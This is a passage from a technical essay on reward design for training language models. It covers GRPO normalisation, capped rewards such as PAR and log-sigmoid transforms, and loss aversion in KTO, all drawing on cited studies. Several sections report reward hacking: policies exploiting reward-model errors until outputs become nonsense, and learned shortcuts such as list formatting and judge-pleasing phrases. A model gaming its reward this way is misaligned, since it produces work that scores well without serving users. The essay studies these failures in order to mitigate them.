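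The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is correct with probability p. In a large group, the mean is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are therefore

correct answer: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong answer: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Subtracting the mean does not affect the average update, which without the division would be ∇p, the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. With the division, it is

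average update = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

so each prompt has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Weight of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 3.33 |

GRPO gives more weight to an extra percentage point on a very easy or very hard prompt than to one on a prompt of medium difficulty. Following earlier work, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe its objective as the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the pass rate on a prompt. Suppose a change to the model raises the pass rate on one prompt from 90% to 94% and lowers it on another from 50% to 44%. The average pass rate falls, but GRPO's objective rises, because the gain counts for 0.149 and the loss for 0.120.

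Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect from Llama 3.1 8B's pass rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, a simulation gave a smaller rise, from 14.3% to 17.0%. The simulation trained a separate one-parameter policy for each problem, not a language model.

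Small groups reduce the effect because they often contain only correct or only wrong answers, and such groups give no signal. The chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of size G with pass rate p. At a pass rate of 10%, it is 43% for a group of eight. Across the whole set of problems, the figure was 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards these groups and samples new ones, but the remaining groups make hard prompts look easier than they are. At a true pass rate of 10%, the remaining groups of eight average about 18% correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the resulting bias but does not remove it.

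### Groups of two and very small gaps

When GRPO compares two answers, the mean lies halfway between their scores, and the standard deviation is half the gap. The better answer therefore always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so ratings of 9 and 2 have the same effect as ratings of 6.01 and 6.

Group size affects how the policy treats risk as well as how much computing is needed, so it can change which approach the policy learns. Suppose one approach always scores 7, and another scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 6 otherwise. The uncertain approach has the higher average, 7.6, but it loses to the safe one 60% of the time, so groups of two favour the safe approach. In very large groups, the advantage is proportional to the distance from the mean, so the uncertain approach does better.

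In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), Vojnovic and Yun worked out where training settles when GRPO includes a KL penalty. Under the standard objective from the first section, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

so an answer becomes more likely in proportion to an exponential of its reward. With GRPO, and leaving aside its limits on the size of each update, the policy settles at

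π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the average advantage of answer y in groups drawn from that same policy. An answer that the policy still gives must therefore have an average advantage below β.

For a question with two possible answers, this makes the policy give the better one almost every time. In a large group, the better answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), where p is now the probability that the policy gives that answer. The advantage falls below β only if p is greater than 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, p has to exceed 99.8%. With groups of two and consistent scores, p has to be at least 96%.

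These results do not depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the starting model gives the better answer 10% of the time, and that answer scores only 0.01 more than the other. The standard objective with β = 0.04 would raise the better answer's probability to 12.5%, while GRPO with large groups would raise it to 99.9%. If the judge consistently scores answers slightly higher for an irrelevant feature, such as a stock opening phrase, GRPO can push the policy towards that feature as strongly as towards a large improvement in quality.

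The division can also magnify random errors. If the answers in a group are almost equally good, most of the spread in their scores may be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

Vojnovic and Yun also found that GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Both correcting the penalty and removing the division makes the objective similar to the standard one.

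### Is the division worth keeping?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued against dividing by the standard deviation because it weights prompts unevenly, which the paper called a difficulty bias. It also objected to GRPO's practice of dividing each answer's contribution by its length. This gives a long wrong answer a weaker penalty per word than a short one, which can teach the policy to ramble when it is wrong. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. On mathematics problems, it produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO with similar overall reasoning performance. Since Liu and colleagues made both changes at once, and the length correction would be expected to shorten wrong answers, the experiment reveals little about the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

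*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later defended the division as a way of choosing step sizes. On very easy and very hard prompts, the pass rate curves less sharply as the parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. The paper proves that this speeds up learning under certain conditions, including that the updates for different prompts don't interfere with each other. In its experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters and made no clear difference to one with 7 billion.

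Other tests on mathematics also found small effects. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with one billion parameters reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs with Dr. GRPO, against 52.6% in a run with GRPO. The gap was about as large as the difference between repeated runs. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

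The evidence against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger for tasks that require a model to express uncertainty. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events under rules that reward honest probabilities. The division made the forecasts steadily worse and too extreme, although the model picked the right outcome about as often.

For example, suppose a type of event occurs 70% of the time, and a group contains forecasts of 68%, 70% and 72%. The reward is minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 72% forecast scores 0.012 above the group average if the event happens and 0.028 below it if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these almost cancel, so training keeps the forecast near 70%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the advantages to about +1.2 and −1.2. Their weighted average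 is +0.48, so training pushes the forecast upwards. The same happens at 80% and 90%, until the model is almost certain of an event that occurs only 70% of the time.

This suggests that the division is risky when even the best policy's rewards depend on chance. They do in forecasting, where changing the weights of the possible outcomes changes which forecast is best. If a policy can eventually solve every mathematics problem, the weights affect only how quickly it learns to do so. Consistent with this, the 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* found that removing the division raised scores for expressing uncertainty accurately by an average of 0.06.

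Simply removing the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Average accuracy was similar with the division (30.2%) and without it (29.3%), but 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division and 0% did without it. Normalising each reward separately before combining them gave the best results, with 32.8% accuracy and 81% correct format.

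### When one answer changes another's reward

The usual proof that a group average is harmless assumes that an answer does not affect the rewards of the other answers in its group. Some newer rewards break this assumption by design. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might give each one a bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

In a group of two answers, both get the same diversity bonus, so subtracting the group average removes it. Two good but different answers get advantages of 0, as do two copies of the same good answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. For a group of size K, GRPO's average update gives an answer's effect on its groupmates' rewards a weight of −1/(K − 1), but improving the whole group would require a weight of +1. An answer therefore loses credit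 for raising its groupmates' rewards. A pairwise diversity bonus keeps only a third of its proper strength in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight.

Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where they wanted the model's answers to match the spread of human opinion. They rewarded popular answers and penalised duplicates within a group. With groups of two, GRPO cancelled the penalty for duplicates, and the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward, a version of Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

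Counting wins within a group is different because each win for one answer is a loss for another, so the group's total is constant and no policy can raise it. GRPO still makes answers that beat others in their group more likely, which is the purpose of the within-group version of Wang and colleagues' method. This competition is useful when the developer wants the best answer, but it does harm if the reward is meant to improve the group as a whole.

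## Capping the reward for going past the reference

If the reward is the plain difference, r − r_ref, the tenth point above the reference adds as much reward as the first. This is risky when the score comes from a reward model, because the highest scores are often mistakes. Reward models learn from comparisons of ordinary answers, and a policy in training can find strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. One remedy is to pass the difference through a curve that flattens above the reference, so that a huge lead gets only slightly more reward than a modest one.

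Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward, or PAR:

reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid function σ, an S-shaped curve, gives the Bradley–Terry win rate, so PAR's reward for each answer is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats the reference. The starting model generates the reference answers. If there are several references, PAR averages the estimates.

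Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier used the logarithm of the same quantity:

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

They also set a more demanding reference. For helpfulness, r_ref was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal.

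The slope of each curve gives the extra reward per point for a small improvement. It is σ(1 − σ) for the sigmoid and 1 − σ for the log-sigmoid.

| Lead over the reference | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are almost equally flat far above the reference. Far below it, the sigmoid adds almost no reward when a very poor answer improves, while the log-sigmoid adds nearly one point of reward per point of score.

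### Where the logarithm comes from

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues began with the policy they wanted and worked back to the reward. Suppose someone draws answers from the starting model π₀ and keeps each one with a probability equal to its chance of beating the reference. The answers that remain follow the distribution

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × σ(r(y) − r_ref)

Training with a KL penalty instead multiplies π₀(y) by e^(reward/β). The two methods match when β is 1 and the reward is log σ(r − r_ref). With that reward, the selection becomes stricter as β decreases.

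If one answer beats a good reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, a reader would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. For two poor answers that win 0.1% and 1% of the time, the log-sigmoid still raises the relative odds of the better one by a factor of 10, but the sigmoid raises them by a factor of only 1.01.

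The logarithm also helps when a developer adds up several rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second answer's extreme lead on harmlessness makes up for its weakness on helpfulness. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgements are independent, these are the chances of beating the reference on both measures.

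### What the cap did in training

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using PPO with a weak KL penalty. They compared PAR with the raw reward and seven other remedies. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The first column shows results after one pass through about 33,000 training prompts. The second shows results for the version that did best on a separate set of test prompts during training.

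| Reward | After one pass | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score with the effect of length separated out (ODIN) | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reward model trained to avoid extreme scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Score rescaled by its running mean and spread | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
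| Merged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum (Minmax) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With the raw reward, the score kept rising while the win rate collapsed. By the end, the model answered a request for presentation slides about chips in aerospace with text that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics". The collapse started when the average score reached about 6, a level that PAR and Minmax never passed. Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the running average, so the reward had no fixed ceiling.

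PAR kept the policy from getting worse, but it didn't produce a better model than stopping the raw-reward run at the right moment. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and say PAR's advantage is a wider range of good stopping points. They also say it beats the other methods by at least 5 percentage points, but in their own results it beats Minmax by 3.8.

A cap helps because it limits how much the policy can gain from scores that may be wrong. The reward model's estimates matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to a predicted win rate of about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and became unreliable above that. Beyond that lead, the sigmoid can add at most 0.2 to the reward, whereas the raw score can rise without limit.

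The slope never quite reaches zero, so some incentive to exploit errors remains. Unlike Minmax and WARM, PAR held up over a second pass through the data, but Fu and colleagues still call reward hacking "ultimately unavoidable under sufficiently long training horizons".

To work well, a curve needs to be centred on a reference score for each prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't fix how scores compare across prompts, so a score of 3 might be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Without centring, a prompt can start on a flat part of the curve. In Fu and colleagues' tests, centred curves reached higher win rates than uncentred ones. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, while the sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

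Wang, Nagpal and colleagues similarly tested the two components separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as the invariance result predicts for a fixed reference. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt led to worse performance than using the raw reward.

Their full method did better than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to two judges not used in training. It also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. These results favour the log-sigmoid more than those of Fu and colleagues. The two teams used different models, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training. A curve that gives better results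 at each distance can still let a long run move the policy too far from the starting model.

How much the cap helps also depends on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO, even on raw scores, and PAR gave only a slight improvement. They suggest that GRPO is more stable because it has no second network to predict rewards. GRPO also undoes much of the cap, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Three answers that lead the reference by 4, 5 and 6 points get sigmoid rewards of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. After GRPO's rescaling, the best of them has an advantage of +1.00, compared with +1.22 on raw scores.

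### The attitude to risk in the curve

A curve, like a threshold, can change whether a safe or an uncertain approach gets more reward. Suppose a policy can choose between an approach that always ends 1 point above the reference and one that is equally likely to end 4 points above or 1.5 points below. The uncertain approach has the higher average score, 1.25 points above the reference, but the sigmoid gives the safe one a higher average reward.

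Now suppose the reference is much stronger. The safe approach always ends 2 points below it, and the uncertain one ends either 0.5 above or 5 below. The uncertain approach has the lower average, −2.25 versus −2, but this time the sigmoid gives it a higher average reward.

| Average reward | Sure +1 | +4 or −1.5 | Sure −2 | +0.5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 1.25 | −2 | −2.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
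| Log-sigmoid | −0.31 | −0.86 | −2.13 | −2.74 |

The sigmoid rewards caution when the policy is ahead of the reference and risk-taking when it is behind, a pattern that prospect theory also predicts for people. The log-sigmoid rewards caution in both cases because its slope decreases throughout.

When the uncertainty in the score is small, the average score a policy should give up to avoid the risk is about half the score's variance times a coefficient. The coefficient is 2σ − 1 for the sigmoid, which is negative below the reference, and σ for the log-sigmoid, which is always positive. From 2 points behind the reference to 2 points ahead, the coefficient rises from −0.76 to 0.76 for the sigmoid and from 0.12 to 0.88 for the log-sigmoid.

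If win-or-lose verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, any reward based on them encourages the same risk-taking as the sigmoid. Gambling when behind is sensible if winning is the real aim, but it is a bad habit to teach an assistant that should give a reliable partial answer when it can't give a complete one. Against a very strong reference, a partial answer almost always loses, while a confident guess at the full answer sometimes wins.

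### What people do near a target

People working towards a target face a similar choice about how hard to work and when to stop. In *Goals as reference points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argued that a goal divides results into gains and losses, with diminishing sensitivity on both sides. In one of their problems, retold on the teaching page *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish each stop, exhausted, after 35 sit-ups. Sally's goal was 31 and Trish's was 39, so Sally is pleased and Trish is disappointed.

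Marathon times provide evidence on a much larger scale. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014) analysed 9.5 million finishes and found that times bunch just below round numbers. The minute before three hours had 51.4% more finishers than the minute after, and the difference at four hours was 29.6%.

The bunching came partly from pacing throughout the race and partly from effort at the end. Over the last 2.2 kilometres, runners on pace to finish in about four hours slowed by 6–8%, while those on pace for somewhat faster or slower times slowed by 8–11%. Prizes and qualifying times could not explain the pattern, which also appeared in races with fewer than 200 finishers, where there were no official pacemakers.

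Allen and colleagues proved that bunching at a target could result from a jump in satisfaction at the target, satisfaction that rises more steeply below it, or faster diminishing returns above it, so bunching alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Only the last involves people reducing their effort after reaching the target, which is the closest parallel to a capped reward.

Evidence on daily income targets is more disputed. A taxi driver who stops on reaching a fixed income works half as many hours when hourly earnings double, which economists call an elasticity of −1. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found significantly negative elasticities in two of three samples, with an average near −1 for inexperienced drivers.

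Henry Farber challenged this interpretation in several papers. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he found that a driver's apparent target varied a lot from day to day and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it. For *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), he used electronic records of about 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers and found that most drivers worked longer when hourly earnings were higher. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to respond more.

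Farber also found about 7% fewer taxis on the road in rainy hours. This could not have been because drivers reached their targets early, as is popularly believed, since hourly earnings were no higher in the rain.

Later work allows for targets that move during a shift. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers did work less after earning more, but recent earnings had a much stronger effect than earnings from earlier in the shift. They explain this with a reference point that gradually adjusts to the day's earnings. In experiments on work and exchange, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, found wide variation in how people weigh gains against losses, so an average over many drivers may hide drivers who respond in opposite ways.

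### Predictions for trained models

The closest thing to effort in training is the loss an improvement causes elsewhere, such as a larger KL penalty or worse answers to other prompts. Suppose each extra point of score lowers reward elsewhere by 0.2. Under the sigmoid, a policy that starts level with the reference should stop improving about 1 point above it, where the slope falls to 0.2. A policy that starts 3 points behind should not improve at all, because reaching that same level would add only 0.68 of reward and lose 0.79 elsewhere.

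The curve is smooth, so it predicts a broad cluster of scores above the reference instead of the sharp bunching seen in marathon times. It also predicts that the model will neglect cases where the reference is out of reach. People may behave differently in such cases. Allen and colleagues found that runners who fell far behind their early pace still bunched at finishing times just under slower round numbers, as if they had adopted new targets. With a fixed reference score, the model gets no easier target unless the developer lowers the reference.

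The same arithmetic can reward a change that loses more on one prompt than it gains on another. Gaining 1 point on a prompt where the policy is level with the reference adds 0.23 of reward, while losing 2 points on a prompt where the policy was 4 ahead subtracts only 0.10. Training therefore favours a change that does both, even though the total score falls.

Fu and colleagues tested part of this with a steeper sigmoid whose midpoint lay 3 points above the reference, so the policy started on the flat lower part of the curve. Its win rate was lower early on, and it showed reward hacking later. The lower early win rate fits the prediction that a sigmoid gives little training signal when the policy is far below the midpoint, although the steeper curve may also have contributed.

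Partial evidence suggests that a cap reduces the incentive to excel. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies about equally far from the starting model and found that those trained with the log-sigmoid had fewer very high and very low scores than those trained with raw rewards. But the scores came from the reward model used in training, so the missing high scores could have belonged to excellent answers or to answers that exploited the reward model's errors. Telling them apart would require an independent judge to grade the best answers on an absolute scale.

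Neither team tested whether the sigmoid teaches a policy to gamble when it scores below the reference. An experiment could use questions on which a model can either give a reliable partial answer or guess at a complete one. One training run would use references weaker than the partial answer, and another would use stronger ones. If the policy learns the risk preference implied by the formula, the sigmoid should produce more guessing with the stronger references, and the log-sigmoid should not favor guessing when guesses score lower on average than the partial answer.

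## Counting losses more than gains

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are smooth at the reference score. A developer can instead put a kink there, so that each point lost below the reference counts for more than each point gained above it. The right weight for losses in a training reward depends on how much harm a loss does. Doubling them would roughly match the usual estimate of loss aversion in people, but researchers still dispute that estimate.

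### How loss-averse people are

Many measurements of loss aversion use gambles. If someone is only just willing to accept a coin toss that could win $20 or lose $10, the $10 loss weighs as much as the $20 gain, and the loss-aversion coefficient λ is about 2. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

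The individual estimates vary widely. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), gives a median of 1.69, with about 94% of estimates above 1. It also describes two smaller meta-analyses with lower averages. One refitted a single model to the raw data from published gambling experiments and got 1.31. The other covered consumers' choices between brands and got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model.

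Some of the variation may come from the gambles. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) asked people to accept or reject a series of 50–50 gambles and varied the largest gain and the largest loss on offer. The table shows the median λ in three of their four experiments.

| Experiment | Gains to $40, losses to $20 | Equal ranges | Gains to $20, losses to $40 |
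|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 1.79 | 1.00 and 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Online, repeated | 1.59 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Laboratory, with real money | 1.81 | 1.23 | 0.93 |

Walasek and Stewart had predicted this pattern from a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have seen. When losses range up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss and a $20 gain are each halfway up their range, so they should feel equally large, which would look like a λ of 2.

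In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, André and de Langhe (2020) objected that the groups had faced different gambles. When they used only the gambles that all groups had seen, λ no longer differed between groups. The reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, concedes this but notes that the groups accepted those shared gambles at very different rates. It also reports that a person's λ estimated from one random half of their choices barely predicts their λ in the other half. One reason is that accept-or-reject choices cannot reliably separate a greater weight on losses from a general reluctance to gamble.

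Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, went further and argued that belief in loss aversion had persisted despite contrary evidence. Gal wrote in a Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, that price increases do not affect shoppers more than price cuts, and that warnings of loss persuade people no better than promises of gain. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but thought their overall message worthwhile.

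Later data support a middle position. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues studied 17,720 people and found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, although weaker among people who knew more about the subject. A follow-up by Zeif and Yechiam, listed in FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* entry, replicated the result with the original method but found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

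An average near 2 fairly summarizes the published estimates of loss aversion, but it is not a constant of human nature that a developer could copy into a reward.

### Pay framed as a loss

If losses weigh more than gains, an employer might get more work for the same money by paying a bonus in advance and taking back whatever the worker fails to earn. In one experiment, 268 students counted the 1s in grids of digits. In one round they earned 25 cents per grid. In another they received $25 at the start and returned 25 cents for each grid short of 100. A student who completed 30 grids kept $7.50 in either round. A learning algorithm rewarded with the unweighted difference between its pay and $25 would have the same best policy under both contracts, and the same is true of any other fixed reference.

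Two field experiments made the idea popular. In Chicago Heights, Illinois, Roland Fryer, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff gave some teachers a bonus at the start of the year and took it back if their students improved too little. Other teachers could earn a bonus at the end of the year. Across two waves, the prepaid bonus raised mathematics scores by about 0.12 standard deviations and the year-end bonus by about 0.05, but the prepaid bonus had a large effect in the first wave and none in the second. In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (2012), Hossain and List found that framing a team bonus as a loss raised output at a Chinese factory by about 1%.

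A 2022 meta-analysis, published with the grid-counting experiment, pooled 26 experiments that compared the two kinds of contract. Loss framing raised performance by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by only 0.02 in field experiments (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07). Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. Correcting for this reduced the laboratory estimate to 0.02 as well. In the grid-counting experiment, the students completed an average of 30.2 grids under the loss frame and 29.3 under the gain frame, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. Almost all the difference came from the 22% of students who said they preferred the loss frame.

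Field results also conflict. Bulte, List and Van Soest (2019) found that loss framing raised output among 1,000 workers in Uganda. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, found the opposite when they randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses before or after the sales period. An earlier draft estimated that loss framing reduced vehicle sales by 5% and cost $45 million in revenue over four months, but the published version describes the estimates as somewhat imprecise.

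Pierce and colleagues' explanation is relevant to training. They showed theoretically that loss framing can reward people for taking costly steps to avoid risk and for dividing their effort badly between tasks. People can avoid a loss by working harder, but also by playing it safe or cheating. One laboratory experiment in the meta-analysis found more cheating under loss framing and no clear gain in output.

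### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues based Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) on prospect theory. When KTO appeared in 2024, a common alternative was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. KTO needs only single answers labeled good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs up or down.

KTO starts from how much more likely the policy π has made an answer than the starting model π₀ did:

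r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

It compares r with a reference point z₀ and passes the difference through the sigmoid σ:

value of a good answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

β sets how quickly the value curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Training maximises the average value. This is equivalent to minimising the average of each answer's weight minus its value, which is the method's "loss" in the machine-learning sense.

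The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, which is the average r of the policy's own answers. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised r to 20 for a good answer. If z₀ is 5, the answer's value is σ(1.5), or 0.82. If z₀ is also 20, the value is 0.5, the same as before training. Making a good answer more likely therefore doesn't raise its value if the policy's typical answers move just as far from the starting model.

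Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow because it requires many new answers from the policy. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt and averages r over these mismatched pairs. It uses this average as the reference point, or 0 if the average is negative. The estimate is biased but quick to compute. The value of z₀ changes as the policy changes, but each update treats it as a constant, so the policy is not directly trained to lower it.

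In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers. In another comparison, KTO scored 53.5 against DPO's 40.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 52.6 against 44.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

These gains did not come from loss aversion, because both weights were 1 in that comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried other weights for good answers while keeping the weight for bad answers at 1:

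| Weight on good answers | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The setting in the top row, which gives bad answers twice the weight of good ones, is closest to the human estimates and had by far the worst score on BIG-Bench Hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommended giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, adjusted for the number of each. They suggested giving bad answers more weight only where avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic text.

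The shape of the curve mattered more. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut the BIG-Bench Hard score to 6.1, and replacing it with the log-sigmoid cut it to 43.2. Removing the reference point lowered the score by only 3.6 points. The sigmoid likely helps partly because it is flat at both ends, so answers whose probabilities have moved far in the wrong direction have little effect on training. Some of those answers are probably mislabeled.

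KTO's weights also differ from λ in prospect theory because they depend on an answer's label, while λ depends on which side of the reference point the outcome falls. Early in training, a good answer can have an r below z₀ and still receive the weight for good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues noted this difference and left a closer match to future work.

### Do other training methods contain a value function?

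Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that DPO, PPO and KTO all belong to a broad family they called human-aware losses. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extended the argument to GRPO. In that paper's account, all these methods assign value to an answer relative to a reference point, but differ in how they set that point and in the shape of the value curve.

In DPO, the reference point is the rejected answer and the curve is the log-sigmoid. Relative to a tie, a lead of 2 adds 0.57 to the value and a deficit of 2 subtracts 1.43, so the loss counts about 2.5 times as much. Very small leads and deficits count almost equally. The family's definition requires only that the curve never fall as r rises, so losses don't have to count more than gains, and even the straight line that did so badly in KTO's tests qualifies.

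*Humanline* also considers how people misjudge probabilities. If a gamble has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100, a person might act as if the chances were 50% and 30%, overweighting the extreme outcome. PPO and GRPO ignore some updates when the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has already moved too far. Developers introduced this clipping to keep training stable, but Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh proved that it is a special case of a sampling rule that imitates this human distortion of probabilities.

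They then modified existing methods to regularly update the model that the policy is compared with, and to clip increases and decreases in token probabilities at different limits. On instruction-following, training on fresh answers from the policy had produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on stored answers, and the two changes closed this gap. On mathematics, the changes allowed training to collect new answers up to 64 times less often without doing worse.

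This worked only if the starting model was fairly likely to produce the stored answers. The results support the training method more than the psychological theory behind it, because Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes. Limits that just keep the updates stable might work equally well.

### When the policy itself avoids losses

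KTO's curve models a reader and applies to changes in an answer's probability, so it doesn't necessarily make the policy loss-averse. A loss-averse policy turns down gambles that would improve its results on average, and the direct way to teach this is to count losses more than gains when rewarding results.

Suppose a policy can either return a draft unchanged or edit it. The edit improves the draft by 3 points with probability 0.6 and worsens it by 3 with probability 0.4. If the draft is the reference, the average reward for editing is

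with a linear reward: 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = +0.6

with losses doubled: 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6

Returning the draft unchanged gets a reward of 0 in both cases, so the best policy makes the edit under the linear reward and leaves the draft alone when losses are doubled. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equally large, an edit has a positive expected reward only if its chance of success is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 67% when λ is 2.

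The caution depends on where the reference is. Suppose the draft scores 6, so that the edit leads to a 9 or a 3, and the developer compares the result with some other fixed score, still doubling losses:

| Reference score | Reward for the unchanged draft | Average reward for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 9 | −6 | −4.8 |

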